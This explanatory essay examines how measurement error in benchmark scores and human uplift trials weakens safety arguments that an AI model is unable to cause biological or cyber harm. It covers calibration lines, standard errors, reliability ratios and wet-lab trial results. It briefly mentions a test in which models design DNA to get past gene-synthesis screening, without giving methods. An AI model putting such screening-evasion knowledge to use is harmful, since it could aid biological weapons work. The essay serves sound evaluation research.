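# Measurement error when AI benchmark scores are calibrated against evidence of harm

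## From benchmark scores to claims that a model cannot cause harm

An inability argument is an argument that an AI model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. For example, a developer might argue that it can release a model without special safeguards against biological weapons use because the model cannot give a novice real help towards making such a weapon. The idea comes from work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, long used in aviation and nuclear power, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) named inability as one of four grounds on which a developer could defend an advanced AI system. Later that year, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) applied the idea to cyberattacks. It derived test tasks from accounts of how an attacker might use an AI system to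 do damage, and used a model's results on those tasks as evidence of what the model could not do.

Good evidence of a model's uplift is expensive to collect. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. The most direct way to measure it is a human uplift study, in which researchers usually give randomly chosen participants access to the model and compare their results with those of a control group. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies or were running one. Ten of the experts had worked on only one. Six of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews dealt mainly with biology, and the experts expected three of the 16 never to be made public, for proprietary or security reasons.

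Developers release models faster than anyone can run trials on them. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capability, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. The argument that such a model cannot cause harm then has to rely more on cheaper tests.

### Three steps from score to claim

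The developer first tests the model on a proxy benchmark, a cheap automated evaluation whose score stands in for a capability that is expensive to measure directly.

An analyst then has to convert the score into evidence about harm. A few models have both a benchmark score and an anchor study. An anchor study is an expensive, more realistic study, such as a human uplift trial, that ties benchmark scores to harm potential. The analyst can plot these models with score on the horizontal axis and measured uplift on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line through the points. This line, called the calibration line, gives a predicted uplift for any score, including that of a new model without a trial.

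Last, the developer compares the predicted uplift with a harm threshold, the level of uplift at which it judges the danger unacceptable. It uses the line to find the benchmark score that corresponds to this threshold, and declares any model below that cut-off score unable to cause the harm. If the line is right, the developer can use one set of trials to assess many later models.

In practice, the conversion from scores to claims about harm can be much looser. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used two long virology tasks in which a model must design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, and counted an end-to-end score above 0.80 as notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, it used the average human expert score, 0.221, as the threshold. Both numbers work as cut-offs, but neither comes with an estimate of how much uplift a model that just reaches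 it would provide. The expert average shows how a model compares with people who take the same test, but not how far a novice would get in a laboratory with the model's help.

A third test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, requires a model to design DNA fragments that assemble into pathogenic viruses and get past the screening that gene-synthesis companies apply to orders. The automatic grading can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus. Anthropic plans to retire the test, and is increasingly concerned that its results are not meaningful proxies for whether the designs are biologically viable. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for only one of ten pathogens, well short of the level that Anthropic had set for even low concern, but this offers little reassurance because the link between score and harm is doubtful.

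Safety benchmarks outside biology have a similar gap. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79 percent rely mainly or wholly on pass–fail proportions. They object that benchmark designers risk presenting these proportions as probabilities of unsafe behaviour, and that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm. Many of the benchmarks they reviewed test what a model is willing to produce rather than what it is able to do, so the finding applies only partly to arguments that a model is unable to cause harm. The objection does apply to these arguments, which also need evidence of how much harm a given difference in score represents. A calibration line is one attempt to provide that evidence.

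### Where inability claims stand

Anthropic's policy sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known types of weapon and deploy them with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can substitute for scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

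Anthropic no longer argues that its most capable models fall short of the lower threshold. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, but treats the model as if it did and relies on safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. The benchmark scores would not have supported a claim that the model falls short anyway. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks and 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, all above the mark.

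Anthropic still claims that its models do not cross the CB-2 threshold, but that claim has become harder to make. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and in September it did the same for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated CB-2 threshold among the changes to its policy since the previous such report, so judgments from different months may rest on different wordings.

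The most recent case is Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is generally available and has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic again concluded that the model falls short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees but complains that nobody outside the company can tell how high a number would have led Anthropic to conclude otherwise.

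That complaint is fair, because the CB-2 verdicts rest heavily on human judgements, and those judgements are mixed. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biology experts who tested the model gave it a median of 2 on an uplift scale from 0 to 4. Among the chemistry experts, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, five PhD-level biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. This suggests that the model closed much of the gap in expertise, though the task was defensive and there were only five teams.

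The results of a later exercise with Mythos 5.2 are also hard to reduce to a single figure. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. If a developer set a harm threshold on a stated scale, with a calibration line leading to it, the developer could say in advance which results would change its mind, and others could criticize the claim that a model cannot cause harm on ordinary statistical grounds.

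Assessments already rely more on automated scores for models behind the frontier. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Mythos 5 had already fallen short of that threshold. This inability argument by comparison needs no fitted line, but it does require the benchmarks to rank the two models correctly on the relevant capability.

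### The measurement model

Neither the score nor the trial result is exact. A small statistical model, with one set of values for each AI model, keeps the sources of error apart:

X = x + u

Y = y + v

y = a + bx + e

X is the observed benchmark score. The true score, x, is the average score the AI model would get over many equivalent sets of questions and many repeated attempts. The benchmark error, u, is the difference between X and x. For example, when Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. This reversed their ranking, though Anthropic considers the differences too small to be meaningful for CB-1. Some of the change may come from the new settings rather than from chance.

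The true uplift, y, is expressed here as the log risk ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the success rate with AI to the success rate without it. Zero means no uplift, and a negative value means that people did worse with the AI. Negative values do occur, and Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because not all such studies find a gain. Doubling the success rate gives the same y whether the rate rises from 1 to 2 percent or from 20 to 40 percent.

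Y is the observed uplift, which is estimated in an anchor study. The anchor error, v, is the difference between Y and the true uplift. One source of this error is chance differences between small groups of participants.

The third equation describes the relation that the calibration line is meant to capture. The intercept, a, is the uplift that the line gives at a true score of zero. The true slope, b, is the average rise in true uplift for each additional point of true score. Both are the same for every AI model. The last term, e, is the scatter about the line, which statisticians call equation error. It consists of real departures of true uplift from the line, which would remain even with perfect measurement. For example, two AI models with identical true scores might differ in uplift because one is better at explaining laboratory steps to a beginner. Recruiting more participants reduces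 v but does not affect e.

An analyst who fits a line to real data has only X and Y. The naive slope is the ordinary least-squares slope of Y on X, which ignores measurement error. Error in X tends to make this slope flatter than b.

The size of the bias in the naive slope depends on what kind of errors u and v are. The standard starting point is classical error, which is independent of the true value and has a mean of zero. Strong and weak models are then equally prone to errors of a given size, and the errors do not raise or lower the measurements on average. The basic model also assumes that e has a mean of zero and is independent of x, and that u, v and e are independent of one another.

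For the benchmark, the error u has a mean of zero because the true score x is defined as an average. The assumption that u is independent of x is less secure, especially near the ends of the scale, because a model whose true score is 98 out of 100 has little room for error upwards. The definition also leaves some problems out of u. Anthropic found that refusals lowered performance on its CB-1 tests, so it took several scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the training to decline harmful requests. Habitual refusals lower a model's average score, and therefore x itself, so averaging many repeats of the test would bring X closer to x without showing that the model could have done better.

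The assumption that errors have a mean of zero can fail in anchor studies. If people in the control group also use AI tools, the study will tend to understate uplift, however many participants it has. Paskov and colleagues list this contamination among the threats to such studies, along with AI systems that change partway through and participants whose skill with AI differs from that of the people the decision concerns.

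### A running example

The following numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow and do not describe any real benchmark, trial or AI model.

| Quantity | Symbol | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the true scores | mean of x | 50 points |
| Standard deviation (SD) of the true scores | SD of x | 10 points |
| SD of the benchmark error | SD of u | 5 points |
| Mean true uplift, as a log risk ratio | mean of y | 0.8 |
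| True slope | b | 0.03 per point |
| SD of the scatter about the line | SD of e | 0.15 |
| SD of the anchor error | SD of v | 0.4 |
| Harm threshold, as a log risk ratio | – | 1.5 |

The means and SDs describe a population of AI models, and the few models with anchor studies are a sample from it. The line passes through the point where the true score is 50 and the true uplift is 0.8, so the slope determines the intercept. Both kinds of measurement error are classical.

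A log risk ratio of 1.5 means that people with the AI succeed about 4.5 times as often as people without it. Anthropic defines CB-1 by whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic training, without giving a ratio. A developer would have to choose a ratio to use a calibration line, and reasonable people could choose a higher or lower one depending on how often novices succeed unaided and how bad a single success would be.

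## How much of a benchmark score is noise

In the running example, the benchmark error has a standard deviation (SD) of 5 points. To estimate this SD for a real benchmark, an analyst has to look at how many items (questions or tasks) it has, where they came from, how many times the model attempted each one, how the developer set up the test, and who or what graded the answers.

### The sample of items

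A benchmark contains only some of the items that its designers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a huge pool of possible items, so that the true score is the average over the whole pool. If each item counts as either right or wrong, the standard error of the score, which is the typical size of the error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the proportion of correct answers and n is the number of items. A single right-or-wrong item has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging over n independent items divides this by n. With one attempt per item, the formula also covers luck in the model's answers.

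For a model that gets half the tasks right, the standard error of the score is 7.9 percentage points with 40 tasks and 2.9 points with 300. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so with 40 tasks it runs from roughly 35 to 65 percent.

Tests of dangerous capabilities differ widely in length. *Cybench* (2024), a set of hacking challenges, has 40 tasks. BountyBench, which tests AI agents on real software flaws, also has 40, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page. The Virology Capabilities Test had 322 questions at its release, according to the newsletter *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, so a score of 50% would have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points.

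These figures are too low if the items are not independent, and they often aren't. Cybench took its 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. Tasks from one competition may rely on the same tricks or software, so a model that solves one is more likely to solve another, and the second result adds less information than the first. Suppose that 40 tasks come in four groups of ten, and that results within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. The 40 tasks provide about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 7.9 points to 10.9.

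Miller calculated this effect on real data. Allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which poses the same maths problems in many languages, but raised it by only 10 percent on another reading test.

A biology benchmark from Gamow Labs has the same problem. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), AI agents received the records of real laboratory projects and had to decide on the next step. The benchmark has 406 pass–fail criteria, but they belong to only 20 tasks. The model GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 34 to 48. If the criteria were independent, the interval would run from about 36 to 46. The published interval is as wide as roughly 190 independent criteria would give.

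### Repeated runs

A language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives a formula that separates this run noise from the noise that comes from the choice of items. If the model attempts each of n items k times,

variance of the score = s²/n + (p(1 − p) − s²)/(nk)

where s² is the variance, from item to item, of the model's chance of success. Only the second term contains k. More runs show more exactly how well the model does on these particular items, but they can't show how it would have done on others.

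Repeated runs reduce noise more when there are more items that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, about 80 percent of problems had the same result in all five runs. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the most variable one. Miller works through a more favourable case, in which the model's chances of success on each item are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Repetition can then remove up to two-thirds of the variance, narrowing the interval by about 42 percent.

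An analyst who treats five runs of 99 problems as 495 separate results greatly overstates the precision of the score. When Zhou and colleagues did this to show the effect, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. An analyst can also wrongly conclude that there is no run noise if repeated requests return a stored copy of the first answer. This initially happened with 99.8 percent of the repeated requests during data collection for *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of AI graders.

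Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, does not help either. Miller notes that at temperature zero, a true-or-false item with a 60 percent chance of success becomes a certain success, and one with a 40 percent chance becomes a certain failure. This removes the run noise, but the results vary more from item to item. Repeating the runs cannot reduce that variance, which triples in his example.

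Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs, mainly to estimate the noise between runs, and using the rest of the budget for more problems.

### Prompts, graders and answer keys

Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt and on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, time limits and instructions. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), different wordings of the same task are like different items, and their effect shrinks when the analyst averages over several of them. Temperature and scoring method, however, are fixed choices, so averaging more results under one setting does not reduce their effect. The analyst has to try other settings and report how much the score changes.

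The harness can also differ between models. Reilly and colleagues ran each agent in its own vendor's harness. Zhou and colleagues had to let some models write longer answers than others, and made Claude models return their code through a tool call. A difference that helps one model will help it in every run, so repeated runs will not reveal it.

Grading also adds error. Many benchmarks with free-form answers use another language model as the judge. A judge that grades every model strictly lowers all the scores, but one that gives higher grades to a particular model's style inflates that model's score relative to the others. Adding items doesn't reduce this second error because the same bias affects the grade of each new answer.

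A wrong answer key lowers the scores of strong models most. Suppose that 10 percent of the keys are wrong, and that no model gives the wrong answer listed in the key. A model that knows the answers to 80 percent of the items will score about 72, and one that knows 40 percent will score about 36, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 36. Automatic grading can also accept wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues relied on the hidden tests of a programming website, and warn that these tests are not exhaustive and may have accepted faulty programs. They had no further tests to measure how often this happened. The graders in SecureBio's DNA-design test can both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones.

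### Errors that all models share

For a calibration line, the total error in a score matters less than the part that differs between models. Suppose every model takes the same items, and these happen to be unusually hard, so each observed score is 4 points below the true score. All the data on the plot shift 4 points to the left. The slope stays the same, but in the running example the intercept rises by 4 × 0.03 = 0.12.

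This does no damage if the next model takes the same test, because its score will also be 4 points too low and the shifted line already includes that error. But if the developer revises the benchmark and the new items are of average difficulty, the old line will overstate the next model's uplift by 0.12. If the new version is harder than the old one, the line will understate uplift, and a dangerous model could score below the cut-off. Anthropic's two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test gave different scores for the same models, so an analyst should check how the versions compare before plotting results from both together.

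An error that affects only one model moves that model's point sideways. Such errors distort the slope and, on average, flatten it.

Generalizability theory provides a way to separate the two. Educational researchers developed it for exams, where the aim is to tell how much of the variation in marks comes from the students and how much from the questions and examiners. With AI models in place of students, the result of one model on one item in one run is the sum of

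overall mean + model + item + (model × item) + run

The model term is the model's true score relative to the average. The item term is the difficulty of the item for models in general, and it is the same for everyone who takes the test. The model × item term is the interaction, meaning that a particular model finds a particular item easier or harder than its overall ability would suggest. A model may have seen a similar problem in training, for example. When all models take the same n items k times, the variance of the error particular to each model is

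(interaction variance)/n + (run variance)/(nk)

The error formula no longer includes item difficulty. If a single AI judge scores the test, the formula must also include a term for that judge's preference for particular models. Anand shows that this term depends on the number of judges, not the number of items.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares pairs of models with similar scores, item by item, on many benchmarks. As a rule of thumb, the variance of the difference between two scores was about p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of items. It would be twice as large if the two models' errors were unrelated, so about half of each model's sampling variance is common to both. For models scoring near 50%, the error specific to each model then has an SD of about 5.6 points on a 40-task test and 2.0 points on a 300-item test. The 5 points in the running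 example are best read as this model-specific error, and correspond to a test with about 50 independent tasks.

When two models are compared on the same problems, repeated runs are more useful than the figures from Zhou and colleagues suggest. Those figures describe how well a single score would generalize to new problems, and much of that uncertainty comes from item difficulty, which cancels out in the comparison. Wang finds that run noise is usually larger than the item noise that remains. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he puts the standard error of the difference between two models at about 6 points when the analyst ignores the overlap in items, 4 points when the analyst compares the models item by item, and 1 or 2 points when the analyst also averages over many runs. Which source of noise is larger depends on the temperature, though. On a test of code reasoning, run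 noise was larger than item noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, and Zhou and colleagues used 0.3.

The overlap disappears if models take different items. Stanford AIMS Lab's database for BountyBench has 24 items and 10 agents, but results for only 28 percent of the possible agent-item pairs. Seven of the ten agents have a perfect average, each on the items it attempted. Nobody can tell from these averages whether an agent was good or its items were easy, so item difficulty becomes an error particular to each agent.

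### The reliability ratio

The reliability ratio puts this error in proportion to the real differences between models:

reliability ratio = variance of x / (variance of x + variance of u)

In the running example, the true scores have an SD of 10 points and the errors an SD of 5. The ratio is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.80, so 80 percent of the variance in observed scores comes from real differences.

If the same test is given to models closer in ability, whose true scores have an SD of only 4 points, the errors are as large as before but the ratio falls to 16/(16 + 25) = 0.39. More than half of the variation in observed scores is then noise. A benchmark's reliability therefore depends on which models are tested, and the analyst needs the ratio for models like those on the calibration plot. A high figure from a leaderboard that ranges from tiny models to the best available could be badly misleading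 for a handful of frontier models.

When Anand restricted his comparison to ten current frontier models, real differences between the systems made up only 1.9 to 4.2 percent of the variance in individual judgments on three of his four sets of items. Differences also shrink when a test becomes too easy, because strong models bunch together near the top and even a small error can change their order. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which covers 27 models, reports signs of this saturation on the biology part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

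### Estimating the ratio

True scores are not observable, but there are several ways to estimate the ratio.

One method starts from published standard errors. The analyst calculates the variance of the observed scores across models, subtracts the average squared standard error, and divides the result by the observed variance. In the running example the observed variance is 125, so the estimate is (125 − 25)/125 = 0.80. This method can make the estimate too low because the usual standard error formula includes variation in item difficulty, which all the models share. For a 40-task test with the same observed variance, a standard error of 7.9 points gives an estimate of 0.50, but the correct value is 0.75 if half of the error variance is shared. Standard errors that ignore grouping among the items make the estimate too high. Many publications give no standard errors. In an audit of 628 papers,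 Anand found that between 46 and 67 percent reported any kind of uncertainty, and that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had run more than once.

Another way is to run the benchmark twice and correlate the two sets of scores across models. This captures run noise but misses the interaction between models and items, because both runs use the same items and a model that they happen to favor will benefit both times. Suppose that, of the 25 units of error variance in the running example, 15 come from this interaction and 10 from the runs. The correlation between two runs would be (100 + 15)/125 = 0.92, well above the true ratio of 0.80.

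Split halves deal with this better. The analyst divides the items at random into two halves, scores every model on each half, and calculates the correlation r between the halves. Since each half has only half the items, its error variance is twice as large, and r understates the reliability of the full test. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability of the full test = 2r/(1 + r)

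In the running example, each half has an error variance of 50, so r is 100/150 = 0.67, and the formula recovers 0.80. Items from the same source should go in the same half. Otherwise, a model's familiarity with that source will raise or lower both half-scores and be counted as general ability.

The meaning of a reliability estimate also depends on what the analyst splits. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) studied how irrelevant text in a prompt changes a model's success on each question, and split repeated trials on the same questions into halves. The Spearman–Brown formula gave values of at least 0.75 for all eight models on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. This shows that the pattern was stable from run to run, but not whether a model's overall score would be similar on new questions.

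With few models, all of these estimates are rough. Anand tested 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) on three public benchmarks. He could estimate the smallest detectable difference between systems, which depends only on the error, to within about 7 percent. But his estimate of the variance of the true differences between systems had an uncertainty larger than the estimate itself. Estimates from a calibration plot with five or six models would be even rougher. An analyst with so few models may know the size of the error quite well but have little idea of the ratio.

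### Measured reliabilities

Reliability figures from recent studies vary a great deal.

| Score | Compared | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, 30 items, one AI judge (Anand) | 42 systems | 0.46 |
| AlpacaEval 2, same conditions (Anand) | 42 systems | 0.54 |
| Arena-Hard, same conditions (Anand) | 42 systems | 0.74 |
| How well confidence tracks correctness on MMLU (*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026)) | 33 models | 0.93 |
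| Differences between subject areas in that measure (*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*) | 33 models | 0.40 |
| Safe conduct in penetration tests, two scenarios (Ho, in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*) | 4 models | 0.87 |

Anand's three benchmarks test general assistance, and their low reliability figures come partly from the choice of judges. With one judge drawn from his panel of nine, MT-Bench's reliability could not exceed 0.60, however many items it had. That panel included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. If the judge is drawn from only the six current ones, the limit rises to 0.80.

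The two figures for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, come from applying the Spearman–Brown formula to split-half correlations of 0.868 and 0.249. They show how much reliability can fall when an analyst moves from an overall score to a difference between parts of a test. A developer who uses the virology questions from a broader biology benchmark should also expect some loss of reliability, if only because there are fewer questions.

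Ho's figure, from a student project at Stanford, is less impressive than it looks. Differences between models accounted for 75 percent of the variance, the interaction between model and scenario for 22 percent, and differences between scenarios for 3 percent. But two of the four models found at most one vulnerability in each scenario, and received identical safety scores in both scenarios because they did so little. Their consistency raised the reliability but is little evidence of how capable agents behave. Ho warns against treating the results as a ranking.

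Reliability can be very high when the models tested vary widely. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a correlation of 0.96 between MMLU-Pro and the reasoning benchmark BBH across 4,576 models. If the errors on two tests are independent, measurement error multiplies the true correlation between them by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Here that square root must be at least 0.96, so neither test can be very noisy for a population this varied.

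A rough estimate of the noise in Virology Capabilities Test, Cybench and BountyBench scores has to start from the number of items in each benchmark. The following figures use Wang's rule that half of the sampling variance is shared, and assume independent items, one run and scores near 50 percent.

| Items | Model-specific error (SD) | Ratio if true SD is 10 | Ratio if true SD is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
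| 40 (Cybench, BountyBench) | 5.6 points | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 322 (Virology Capabilities Test) | 2.0 points | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The figures for 40 tasks are probably too high, because the tasks in both benchmarks come in groups. BountyBench draws its 40 bounties from only 25 software systems. Wang derived his rule from ordinary accuracy benchmarks, and it may not carry over to long hacking tasks. Still, the difference between the two rows is large, and a virology score can distinguish fairly similar models that a score on 40 hacking tasks mostly cannot.

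A benchmark can have a high ratio without measuring the right thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, the rankings agreed more closely between benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, than between benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Skill at multiple-choice questions helps a model on both halves of a test and in every run, so it counts as part of the true score x. If that skill doesn't help a novice in a laboratory, it adds to the scatter about the line.

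## How much of an uplift result is noise

In the running example, the anchor error has an SD of 0.4 on the log scale, so an error of one SD upwards makes the ratio of success rates look about 1.5 times its true value. Some of this error is chance variation from small numbers, and an analyst can calculate its size from how many people succeeded in each group. The rest comes from how the researchers ran the study and what they counted as success, and published confidence intervals usually leave it out.

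### The largest wet-lab trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work of this kind. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 77 could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 people could use the internet but no AI tools. Nobody taught the participants how to do the experiments or told them which materials they needed.

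The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

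Benchmarks had suggested that the models would help more than this. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post from the evaluation organisation METR (2026) by a researcher who worked on the trial. Active Site, which ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion is reasonable if "large" means a ratio of 3 or more. The harm threshold in the running example is a ratio of about 4.5, well outside the interval. But a developer who considered a doubling of the success rate unacceptable could not use this trial to rule it out.

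### From counts to a standard error

The standard error of a log risk ratio depends on four counts:

SE = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₀)

Here a is the number of people who succeeded with AI, out of n₁, and c is the number who succeeded without it, out of n₀. For the core sequence, this gives

SE = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = √0.424 = 0.65

The log risk ratio is −0.24. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back to ratios gives an interval from 0.22 to 2.8. This is close to the published interval, which Hong and colleagues calculated by a more exact method.

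Nearly all of the variance comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, the reciprocals of the two success counts. The trial's precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many people succeed rather than how many take part. With ten times as many participants and the same four and five successes, the standard error would have been 0.67.

The researchers chose the size of the trial assuming that 40.4 percent of people with language models would complete the core sequence, against 18.8 percent without. Those rates would have produced a standard error of about 0.28. At the much lower rates they observed, they would have needed about 850 participants to reach the same precision.

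Other outcomes of the same trial have very different standard errors. The counts for the individual tasks follow from the published differences and ratios.

| Endpoint | Successes with AI (of 77) | Successes without (of 76) | Risk ratio | Log risk ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 4 | 5 | 0.79 | −0.24 | 0.65 |
| Measuring liquids (micropipetting) | 63 | 59 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
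| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 0.85 | −0.17 | 0.36 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.54 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| RNA quantification | 8 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The anchor error of 0.4 in the running example is about the same as the standard error for virus production, where 23 people succeeded in total.

### The choice of endpoint

On the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of people without them. The standard error is 0.13, so the error variance is about 1/25 of that for the core sequence. This precision might lead an analyst to choose the result as an anchor.

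But keeping cells alive is a routine skill, and someone who has it is still a long way from making a virus. Also, since 55.3 percent of people succeeded without AI, the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1/0.553 = 1.8, even if everyone with AI had succeeded. A developer who used this endpoint would therefore always find uplift below the threshold of 4.5, however capable the AI model was.

Measuring partial progress is a compromise between using an easier task and counting only completed ones. Hong and colleagues set an intermediate milestone for each task in advance. For RNA quantification, 14 people with language models and 7 without reached the milestone, compared with 8 and 5 who completed the task. Using the milestone lowers the standard error from 0.55 to 0.43. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached the step in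 21 of the 22 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a lead at one step tends to carry over to the next.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model that assumes the effects of AI on the five tasks are related, so tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on tasks with few. For the core tasks, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95 percent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this type that was not in the trial, it gives 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The widths of these intervals correspond to a standard error of about 0.32, half the 0.65 of the raw result.

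The added precision depends on the assumption that the effects are related. If language models help people to grow cells but mislead them about DNA, success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second. The researchers also chose this analysis post hoc, because completion rates were low. It is still a sensible way to use sparse data, and other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

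An analyst who needs one value of Y from this trial could defend −0.24 (the main outcome), 0.22 (cell culture), 0.28 (the modelled core tasks) or 0.35 (a typical task). The highest and lowest differ by 0.59, which equals the effect of 20 benchmark points in the running example. The analyst should choose the endpoint before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards amounts to picking the answer. The endpoint should also be the same for every AI model on the plot. If one model's point comes from cell culture and another's from virus production, the difference between the tasks becomes an anchor error.

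### Trials on a computer

Language models helped much more in a study that involved no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without science backgrounds worked on questions from six of the benchmarks, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47, who could program, did longer design and coding tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it.

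The headline result, that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so an odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio for the same data. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a risk ratio of about 3.5. An analyst who took the log of 4.16 as a log risk ratio would plot the study at 1.43 instead of 1.25.

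The two studies' results are far apart, but sampling error alone might explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues give their interval for the odds ratio, so the simplest check is to convert the wet-lab counts to odds as well.

| Result | Log odds ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all tasks | 1.43 | 0.24 |
| Hong and colleagues, core sequence | −0.25 | 0.69 |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 0.58 | 0.34 |

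The gap between the first two rows is 1.68. Its standard error is √(0.24² + 0.69²) = 0.73, so the gap is 2.3 standard errors. If the true odds ratios were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. For cell culture, the gap is 2.0 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain these gaps, but the wet-lab trial was too imprecise to rule it out.

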